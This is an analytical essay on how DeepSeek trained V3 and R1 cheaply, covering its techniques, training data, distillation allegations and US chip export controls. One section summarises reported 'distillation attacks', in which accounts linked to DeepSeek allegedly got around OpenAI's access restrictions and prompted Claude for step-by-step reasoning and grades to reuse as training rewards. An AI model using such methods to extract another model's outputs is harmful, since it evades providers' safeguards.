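| 8-bit arithmetic | No | Yes, at most twice the speed | Yes, half the memory |
| DualPipe and the routing limit | No | Yes | Partly, through similar scheduling |

A technique changes a comparison in FLOP only if it reduces the number of operations. If DeepSeek had trained the same V3 without 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe, and its chips had run at half the speed, pretraining would still have taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP but would have cost $10.7 million instead of $5.3 million. That would halve the progress measured in dollars without changing the progress measured in FLOP.

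Cheaper serving doesn't change either figure for V3's pretraining, but it did lower the cost of R1's reinforcement learning, because much of that stage consisted of generating answers.

V3's engineering added almost nothing to its advantage over Llama 3.1 405B, whose chips ran nearly as fast. But without 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe, DeepSeek's chips would have been idle for longer, which would have cancelled much of the saving in operations from using a mixture of experts.

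The mixture-of-experts design probably doesn't explain the whole elevenfold gap in operations. If it cut operations by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5 compared with a dense model, as in the largest experiment by Dai and colleagues, a factor of 2 to 3 remains. Smaller improvements in method can account for some of that. The rest could come from better data, or from Llama having used more compute than it needed.

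### One jump or an accumulation

| Technique | Earlier work by others | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Basic idea 1991, large language models from 2017 | January 2024 |
| Latent attention | Heads that share keys and values, from 2019 | May 2024, in V2 |
| Balancing by bias | Auxiliary losses, 2020 and 2021 | August 2024 |
| Two-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, 2024 | December 2024, in V3 |
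| 8-bit training | Nvidia's software and several research groups | December 2024, in V3 |
| DualPipe | Schedules that reduce waiting, 2018 to 2023 | December 2024, in V3 |

This record suggests that V3 combined techniques accumulated over time. The technique that saved the most operations was the oldest, and DeepSeek had published its own version eleven months earlier. The techniques new in December 2024 mostly made the chips faster or improved the model slightly. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, writing that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024. DeepSeek attributes V3's lead over V2 partly to a larger model and more training text. V3 takes 1.6 times as many operations per token as V2, so part of the improvement came from using more compute.

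Zhao and colleagues say that V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit training, though they acknowledge that Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. Patel and colleagues write that leading US laboratories were already training this way, but they offer no evidence, and the laboratories don't publish such details. If Patel and colleagues are right, V3 revealed the method to the public without advancing the state of the art.

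Patel and colleagues nevertheless credit DeepSeek with innovations that the leading laboratories had not achieved, and they report that latent attention especially interested those laboratories. Latent attention is the best candidate for a real surprise, but it had been public since V2, and the only benefit that is certain is cheaper serving. It therefore adds little to the case that V3's training cost broke from the trend.

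### What later open models took over

Other developers adopted V3's use of many small experts more widely than its other techniques. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, closely follows V3. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 384 routed experts, eight of which process each token, plus one shared expert, and the model uses latent attention. Alibaba's Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models send each token to eight of 128 small experts, but have no shared expert and keep the older way of sharing keys and values. GLM-4.5, from Z.ai, combines bias-based load balancing and multi-token prediction with the same older form of attention.

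Developers were more selective about the techniques that speed up training. Moonshot avoided 8-bit arithmetic in training Kimi K2 because early tests suggested it might harm the model. It also rejected DualPipe because a second copy of the parameters would have taken too much memory.

DeepSeek's bias method has not replaced auxiliary losses, which penalize uneven use of experts. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with a penalty computed over whole batches, and that version had matched the bias method in DeepSeek's own test. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) still describes auxiliary losses as common in leading mixture-of-experts models, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) calls them a standard remedy and presents DeepSeek's method as the alternative.

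## How much came from data and from other companies' models

V3 took less compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B, and its mixture-of-experts design explains all but a factor of about 2 to 3 of the difference. Some of that remaining factor may come from the text DeepSeek trained on, part of which other companies' models may have written. If V3 or R1 learned from models that took more compute to train, their low compute shows how little a company needs to follow a leader, but it is much weaker evidence of how much it would need to reach the same level from scratch.

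DistilBERT, an early case of distillation, was trained to imitate BERT, a larger language model from Google. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of BERT's training compute. Anyone who compared only the two training runs would see a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT's developers needed BERT first, and the two runs together took 103% of BERT's compute.

DeepSeek also found a large effect when it used R1 as the teacher. In an experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1*, it trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, generating over 5 million answers of its own. It then solved 47.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The other copy was trained only on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and it solved 72.6%.

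DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 itself on reasoning examples from an early version of R1. When it fine-tuned an older model, V2.5, on similar examples, that model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became about twice as long. V3 scored 90.2% on the same test, and GPT-4o scored 74.6%. Part of V3's lead in mathematics therefore probably comes from a model whose cost is not included in the $5.6 million.

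People disagree about whether V3 also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. If those outputs helped V3 as much as doubling its training compute would have, an equally good model trained without them would have needed 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If V3 and GPT-4 were equally capable, the compute needed to reach that level would then have fallen 1.9-fold a year between the two models, instead of 2.8-fold. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the benefit was that large or close to zero.

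### The allegations, from 2024 to 2026

The earliest observation is from 2024, while DeepSeek was developing V3 and R1, whereas most later evidence doesn't fit the timing of these models. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. This doesn't establish that DeepSeek trained on the data, since a laboratory might also collect outputs to compare its own model with a competitor's.

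The accusation became public after R1's release in January 2025. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained R1 on ChatGPT. FDD is a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection against Chinese copying. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said there was "substantial evidence". Patel and colleagues wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models, but showed no evidence. OpenAI, Microsoft and Sacks also gave no data that outsiders could check.

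V3's pretraining took the same number of operations no matter where the text came from. Distillation would therefore change what DeepSeek's low reported costs mean, but it would not make them false. FDD's further argument, that the allegation contradicts those costs, is mistaken.

OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on competition with China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote its claim that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI had raised the matter privately since shortly after R1's release, and that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting results to train its next generation of models. The link to employees makes these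 claims more specific than those of 2025, but they mostly concern what DeepSeek did after finishing V3 and R1. FDD also mentions a claim by some developers that DeepSeek had taken outputs from Google's Gemini, but they made it after the updated R1 of mid-2025, so it too mostly concerns later work.

Anthropic published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), eleven days after OpenAI's memo. The company attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and says it traced the accounts to specific researchers there. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could serve as the reward in another model's reinforcement learning.

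Anthropic gives no dates for these exchanges and does not connect them to V3 or R1. It competes with DeepSeek and uses the findings to argue for export controls. Even if its account is accurate, the exchanges would amount to only 0.005% of V3's pretraining text, assuming 5,000 tokens each. They could matter more in fine-tuning, since DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 800,000 examples. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to two other Chinese companies, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

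By April 2026, some people in Washington treated it as established that R1 came from distillation. Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the House committee that DeepSeek had made R1 through a "distillation attack" and had itself described using external data to improve the model. DeepSeek does describe adding reasoning examples in its R1 paper. But it says that R1-Zero produced the reasoning and that V3 and human annotators rewrote it, so the description is not evidence that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI.

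On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. The memorandum, as quoted by Fudan University, accused entities in China of distilling US models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios warned that distilled products can seem comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. That is a reasonable concern whenever models are compared by the compute they needed to reach the same score. If V3 matched GPT-4o on tests but not in ordinary use, the comparison would overstate how much compute was saved. But the warning is general and adds no evidence about V3.

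### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered the accusation when it submitted the R1 paper to Nature. Scientific American reports that its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the revised paper, they write that they pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. They deny deliberately adding such text in the last phase of pretraining.

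DeepSeek accepts that V3 may have learned something from OpenAI's models, but through chatbot answers on the web, which anyone training on web text could also pick up. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on recent web text too, so the effect should largely cancel out when comparing V3 with Llama. But OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, when chatbot answers were much less common on the web. Part of V3's saving over GPT-4 may therefore come from training on text generated by GPT-4 and related models.

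The denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI. R1 was also trained on about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of which DeepSeek had already used to train V3. DeepSeek had generated V3's examples of this kind with V2.5 and had people check them. If V2.5 was trained on output from another company's model, some of that model's influence could have passed to V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek copied no reasoning examples.

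DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the referees could judge its reply only by how plausible it was. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that the training method probably works without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the reply as convincing as one could expect from any publication.

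### What R1-Zero shows

R1-Zero, the preliminary model, is better evidence than the denial. DeepSeek trained it without the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. Fixed rules based the rewards on the final answer and the format but not on how the model reasoned. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek added worked examples only in the later stages that produced R1. A comparison of the two models therefore limits how much those examples, whoever wrote them, can have contributed:

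| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces, competition programming (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider Polyglot, code editing (%) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

In mathematics and science, R1-Zero had already roughly matched o1, so copied solutions can't explain why R1 was competitive there. But in programming, R1 improved a great deal in the later stages of training, and either copied examples or further reinforcement learning could have helped.

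V3 is also unlikely to have learned o1's way of reasoning from the web, because DeepSeek says V3's pretraining data ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1 that September.

### What R1-Zero leaves open

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that in this kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt is wrong. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. V3's pretrained network was right 15.6% of the time on AIME. If all problems were equally hard, a model with that success rate would solve 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that is right 1% of the time would solve only 15%.

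R1-Zero's success depended on its base model, V3, already being fairly good at guessing answers. Science News points out that other models' outputs on the web may have helped V3 get there. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text, which exposed V3 to many examples of written reasoning. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could get from V3 to o1's level in mathematics without copied solutions, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have built V3 without text from other models.

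DeepSeek partly addressed this with a control experiment, applying the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version, and 18.1% against 4.6% on AIME 2025. So a model can improve its reasoning this way without training on a reasoning model's output. However, Qwen2-Math-7B's training data may still have included solutions written by GPT-4, and 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score.

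The base model mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter dense model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts didn't meaningfully improve AIME scores, while attempts with models of 32 billion parameters or more did. DeepSeek concludes that the method needs a large enough model. But Qwen2-Math improved with only 7 billion parameters, which suggests that the right pretraining data can partly make up for size.

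### Better data as an explanation of progress

Data matters well beyond the question of copying. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares V3 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. Ho's best guess is that overall efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. But the two designs are fairly similar, and Ho finds it hard to see how a mixture of experts and a few changes to attention could produce that gain. Ho suggests that better data may account for most of the measured progress, with much of the rest coming from methods whose advantage grows with scale.

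Ho says Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view. Laboratories once trained on raw web text, but now use heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. This spending shows that laboratories value better data, but not how much compute the data save. DistilBERT gives a figure for the saving, but only for one pair of models. Ho is not fully convinced, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

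There is good reason not to count such gains as improvements in learning algorithms. Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Part of this 600-fold fall comes from cheaper computing and part from the training text, since Karpathy used carefully selected educational material and OpenAI used web pages linked from Reddit. GPT-2's algorithm would presumably have done better on the same tests if it had been trained on Karpathy's text. Attributing the whole fall to better algorithms would therefore overstate how much they improved.

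Synthetic data is hard to separate from algorithmic improvements because an algorithm produces it. R1-Zero learned from its own answers, so its gains could count as either. Algorithmic progress in the broad sense includes both, so the distinction doesn't affect whether V3 was on trend. It matters more for future progress, because gains from distillation depend on someone else paying to train a stronger model.

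### Whether anyone can separate the two in V3

DeepSeek has not published enough to show how much of V3's saving came from data. It reports raising the share of mathematics and programming in the training text, covering more languages and removing more redundant material, but it does not report how much each change helped. In its ablations of two-token prediction and load balancing, it varied the method and kept the text the same. Separating the effect of the data from that of the design would take at least one more run, with V3's design trained on V2's text or on Llama's.

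DeepSeek's tests of four pretrained models do contain a hint. They include both the error in predicting the Pile, a large public collection of texts, and scores on mathematics and programming:

| Pretrained model | Prediction error (bits per byte, lower is better) | MATH (%) | HumanEval, programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 0.606 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.638 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
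| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.542 | 49.0 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.548 | 61.6 | 65.2 |

Qwen predicts the Pile worse than V2 but scores 11 points higher on MATH, as one would expect if Alibaba had chosen its training text with such problems in mind. V3 and Llama predict the Pile about equally well, but V3 scores more than 10 points higher on both tests. All four are base models, tested before any fine-tuning, so anything DeepSeek may have copied for fine-tuning can't explain V3's lead on these tests.

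V3's design plausibly let it predict general text as well as Llama with about an eleventh of the compute, while training text richer in mathematics and code put it ahead on the tests. But that training text probably also lowered V3's prediction error on the Pile, which contains code and scientific papers.

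## Whether chip restrictions drove the efficiency

Design and data explain how DeepSeek trained V3 with so little compute, but not why the company worked so hard to save compute. A popular explanation in January 2025 was that US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China had unintentionally led Chinese engineers to learn to manage with less. If that is right, V3's low cost is partly an effect of the restrictions, which makes it a worse guide to how fast training gets cheaper elsewhere.

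### Which chips each rule allowed

The US announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, it set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, but a chip that stayed within either limit was still legal. US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia's chips contain small fuses, normally used to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew some of them on finished A100s, which slowed the links without reducing their processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule would not work as intended, but it did not ban the A800 and H800 until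 October 2023.

| Date | US decision | Best Nvidia chips China could then buy legally |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on processing power and link speed | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, which stopped sales | None of these |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant licences for the H20 | H20 |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | H200, once shipments began |

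Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that shipments of the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, were still stalled in February 2026 over the conditions attached to the approvals. Selling the newer Blackwell chips to China remained illegal.

For V3, the H800 was only slightly worse than the H100. It did the same amount of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic per second, but Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips inside a machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Heim and Huang judged that the two chips performed similarly for DeepSeek's workloads.

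DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, bought its first large stock of chips before the export restrictions began. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that the fund owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022 and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had that many, all of them large technology firms. The rules did not deprive DeepSeek of the H800s it used for V3, but they did stop it from legally buying more in 2024, the year it developed the model, and left it with the H20, which is much slower at training.

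### The argument from scarcity

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argued that chip restrictions drove DeepSeek's efficiency. It said American companies felt less pressure to use chips well because they could always add more, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by amassing the best hardware and so focused on efficient training. It summarized this as "Scarcity fosters innovation" and concluded that the controls might be speeding up China's progress.

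It would be easy to overrate the difference in incentives, though.

A compute multiplier of 2 saves about $2.7 million on a pretraining run like V3's and $50 million on a $100 million run, so the companies with the most chips have the most to gain from efficiency. Amodei adds that they spend the savings on training smarter models, so their total spending doesn't fall. Chip scarcity could still encourage efficiency, because a company that can't buy more chips at any price values an hour of chip time at more than the $2 rental price. But Heim and Huang point out that DeepSeek could also rent chips from Chinese and foreign cloud providers, which the rules did not prevent.

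The best evidence that chip restrictions drove the efficiency is DeepSeek's engineering around slow links between chips, such as the DualPipe schedule and the rule that each token goes to experts on at most four machines. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who noted that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with limited link speed. CSIS treats this mainly as a sign that DeepSeek did use H800s, but Thompson's observation also suggests that the hardware shaped the design.

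However, the US rule slowed only the links inside each machine. The links between machines ran at about 50 gigabytes per second per chip, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same speed (400 gigabits per second) for Meta's H100 clusters. The four-machine limit reduces traffic between machines, so a company with H100s would have had a similar reason to adopt it. DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism was more clearly a response to the H800. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and constantly exchange partial results, and Zhao and colleagues explain that this works poorly with the H800's reduced link speed.

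The mixture of experts, the technique that saved the most operations, fits the argument even less well. It increases the traffic between chips, so slow links alone would have discouraged DeepSeek from using it. A shortage of chips would still have been a reason to use it, but DeepSeek published its version in January 2024, only three months after the US banned H800 exports to China, so the company probably did much of the work while it could still buy those chips.

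DeepSeek's next major model gives some idea of which choices were workarounds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped the limit on machines and redesigned how it divides the work. The new scheme splits a layer's experts into small groups, so that the chips compute for one group while the network moves tokens for the next. Communication costs no extra time as long as

C / B ≤ 6,144 operations per byte,

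where C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed and B its link speed. Each gigabyte per second of link speed is then enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and DeepSeek advises chip makers that more bandwidth than this brings little benefit. The scheme ran general serving workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Work that may have begun as a response to slow links is thus useful to companies that never faced the restrictions.

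### Replies to the argument

Amodei denied that export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He credited its very talented engineers and argued that its resources were not much smaller than those of its American competitors. He cited the estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, which he guessed was within a factor of 2 to 3 of what the major US companies had.

His argument depends on that estimate, which is disputed. A factor of 2 to 3 implies that a large American company had 100,000 to 150,000 chips. If the leaked transcript of Liang's remarks is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026, and probably no more than that a year earlier. A large American company would have had at least 10 to 15 times as many, and DeepSeek would have been short of chips.

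CSIS offers another explanation for DeepSeek's skill. High-Flyer was among the leading high-frequency trading firms in China. These firms compete to act on news a few billionths of a second sooner, so they employ engineers who get the most out of every machine. US laboratories told CSIS that they recruit such engineers too. DeepSeek might therefore have been unusually efficient even with unlimited chips.

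Heim and Huang argued that serious restrictions began only in October 2023, and that Chinese companies were still using data centres built before then. They expected the controls to have their main effect when these companies needed to replace or expand their clusters, especially if the next generation of models required 100,000 chips. CSIS similarly attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the flaws of the 2022 rule. As long as Nvidia could legally sell A800s and H800s, Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle better chips.

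This defence of the controls also weakens the argument that scarcity drove DeepSeek's efficiency. If the rules had hardly affected DeepSeek by late 2024, V3 doesn't show that they failed, but they also can't have forced much of the innovation in V3. Someone who credits scarcity for V3 has to show that the chip shortage was already severe during 2024.

Heim and Huang also suggest that a company may need many chips to learn how to use fewer, because engineers find efficient methods by trial and error. On this view, High-Flyer's early chip purchases helped make V3 cheap, and a company with a severe shortage of chips could not have developed it.

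Liang said that DeepSeek's problem had "never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips". This is evidence against Amodei's claim that the company was not much more constrained than its rivals. But alongside that remark, Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories had a fourfold disadvantage in efficiency, which conflicts with the idea that scarcity had already made them more efficient than American ones.

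### Redirected effort, faster progress and failed controls

People who said the restrictions had backfired often combined claims that need different evidence. The controls quite likely redirected effort. The way DeepSeek divided work between chips reflects the H800's links, and its later work on Huawei's chips reflects the difficulty of buying Nvidia's. These examples don't show whether the effort would have been more or less productive elsewhere.

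The claim that the controls raised the total rate of progress is much stronger. It would be true only if the pressure to save compute produced more progress than DeepSeek lost by running fewer experiments, and if the results were new to the field. CSIS reports that some of DeepSeek's methods were new, but that US companies had independently discovered others without publishing them. DeepSeek's publication of those already discovered methods may have helped smaller companies, but it did not advance the frontier.

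Whether the controls failed depends on what they were for. They did not stop a Chinese company from training a model at GPT-4o's level. Amodei replies that their purpose is to keep China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. The controls could have failed simply because the H800 was legal, without forcing any innovation, or they could have forced some innovation and still slowed China down overall.

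### How much compute innovation needs

If researchers can develop better methods with little hardware, restricting chips will not slow algorithmic progress much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so checking the result did not require training a model.

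Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries because those countries already have enough hardware. This suggests that the controls did not prevent innovation at DeepSeek. But innovation does not seem to depend on scarcity either, since most of the work in the catalogue comes from places without restrictions.

V3 used 17 of the innovations, and DeepSeek developed five of those. Eleven of the others came from outside China, and one came from a Chinese company before the chip restrictions existed, so the restrictions can't have prompted them. Barnett warns that five probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. One of the five was a test of fill-in-the-middle training, a method other researchers had invented for teaching a model to supply a missing passage.

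The limit of eight H100s tells us little about these five, because Barnett could estimate the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and none of DeepSeek's is among them. His figures for total operations are more useful. The table converts them into time, assuming each chip ran at V3's pretraining speed:

| DeepSeek's work | Operations in the experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight chips | Time on V3's 2,048 chips |
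|---|---|---|---|
| Many small experts | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.4 years | 2.0 days |
| Latent attention | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.8 years | 2.6 days |
| Two-token prediction | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 years | 2.9 days |
| Test of fill-in-the-middle | 8.6 × 10^22 | 1.0 year | 1.4 days |
| Balancing by bias | 2.8 × 10^21 | 12 days | 1 hour |

DeepSeek's cluster could run all the experiments in nine days, but a laboratory with eight chips would have needed about six years and could hardly have done this work. The restrictions of 2022 and 2023 were far too loose to prevent such research, though a much tighter limit might have prevented it.

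These figures are minimums for the compute DeepSeek used, because Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not the failures before them. He also left out closed models and everything after pretraining, including R1's reinforcement learning. He gave each innovation equal weight, so "half of the innovations" may account for much more or less than half of the progress. The compute used to develop new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. He also acknowledges that researchers with less compute might run smaller experiments and look for different methods, an effect his data can't measure.

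In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked whether the resulting methods are useful without much compute. They distinguished compute-independent innovations, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose benefit depends on scale. From published results, they estimated multipliers of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts, both compute-dependent, but only about 1.7 for the compute-independent methods. If they are right, chip restrictions leave small improvements available but make the most valuable ones harder to exploit.

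They then trained small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured the multipliers directly:

| Method | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps values in a steady range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word positions | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
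| Attention heads that share keys and values | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which skips many earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral as model size increased, so the experiment never reached a scale at which they helped. The methods classed as compute-independent lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size, which casts doubt on whether they are independent of compute. Both models were thousands of times smaller than V3, and training stopped after 50,000 steps, compared with about 600,000 for a full run.

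Sanderson and colleagues did not test a mixture of experts, the method that matters most for V3. Their upper estimate of 11 comes from comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, so it also reflects Llama's excessive use of compute. The lower estimate of 7 comes from an older experiment with matched models and is more reliable. The study therefore gives a plausible reason why V3's savings needed a large cluster, but does not show that they did.

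### What happened to DeepSeek's next models

DeepSeek took less than eight months to get from V2 to V3, but V4 did not appear until 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire calls V4 the company's first model with a new architecture since R1. Press reports in August 2025 blamed the wait for R1's successor on a failed attempt to train it with Huawei's chips. If the reports were right, the shortage of Nvidia chips delayed DeepSeek, though pressure from the Chinese authorities to use domestic hardware also contributed.

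V4's larger version, V4-Pro, uses 49 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about three times V3's pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate, which CSIS cites, was that computing resources for AI had been growing 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate DeepSeek would have used almost eight times as much after 16 months. So its training compute grew more slowly than the field's, as one would expect if chips were short, although the company may also have preferred a cheaper run.

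Even so, V4-Pro's final run did not require an illegal fleet of chips. At V3's speed per chip, it would have taken 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about 33 days on 10,000 H800s. Heim and Huang had argued that controls affect everything around a training run more than the run itself, because companies typically use 60% to 80% of their compute to serve users. This prediction held up well. McGuire reports that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still described the company in October as unable to buy the compute it needed.

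Outsiders don't know which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed unnamed sources' claim that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres abroad, had them inspected there, then dismantled and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a US official made a similar accusation and told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald. DeepSeek named its chips in the V3 report, but McGuire notes that it did not for V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* cites Huawei's statement that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Quartz (2026) adds that nobody has disclosed how DeepSeek divided the work between Huawei and Nvidia chips.

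If DeepSeek did use smuggled Blackwells, V4 is poor evidence of what a company can achieve under the restrictions. The smuggling would show that enforcement was weak, and any judgment of DeepSeek's efficiency would have to account for its use of better chips than the restrictions allowed.

DeepSeek's turn to Huawei is clearer evidence that the controls redirected effort. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported in June that a DeepSeek model had been post-trained on Huawei chips, but that Chinese chip makers still struggled with training. On 30 September, DeepSeek released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips (Shan and Patel). The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang called training on domestic chips a major priority and expected deliveries from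 the fourth quarter of 2026. This work takes engineering time that an American laboratory can spend on its models. In the long run, though, it could help China build an alternative to Nvidia, as Brookings had warned.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

Amodei thought V3 was close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. DeepSeek put V4's reasoning 3 to 6 months behind the best models, and the fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations estimated an overall American lead of about seven months. These are rough judgements about different abilities, but they suggest that the gap changed little between late 2024 and April 2026. McGuire credits the controls with the lead, but the same estimates could support a critic who expected stricter controls to widen it.

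Later measurements disagree with one another:

| Date in 2026 | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Performance gap, Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year |
| October | Performance gap, China Daily | About 3% |
| November | Possible lag, Tom's Hardware | Up to nine months |
| December | Artificial Analysis index | Best US model 65, best Chinese model 47 |

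The June figure comes from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the October figure from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. Much of the apparent collapse between October and December comes from a change in the test. In *美国大模型为何再度领先*, 祁 (2026) explains that Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that are not public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, ranked fourth in the old version and twelfth in the new one. 祁 thinks the new index may reveal weaknesses that older benchmarks missed. If so, the gap in the summer was probably larger than 6%, and nobody can tell from these figures whether it grew in the autumn.

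If the gap did grow, chips are only one possible cause. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) lists export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation. 祁 puts more weight on American companies using AI to speed up their own research, which McGuire also mentions. That advantage may depend on having many chips, so the explanations overlap.

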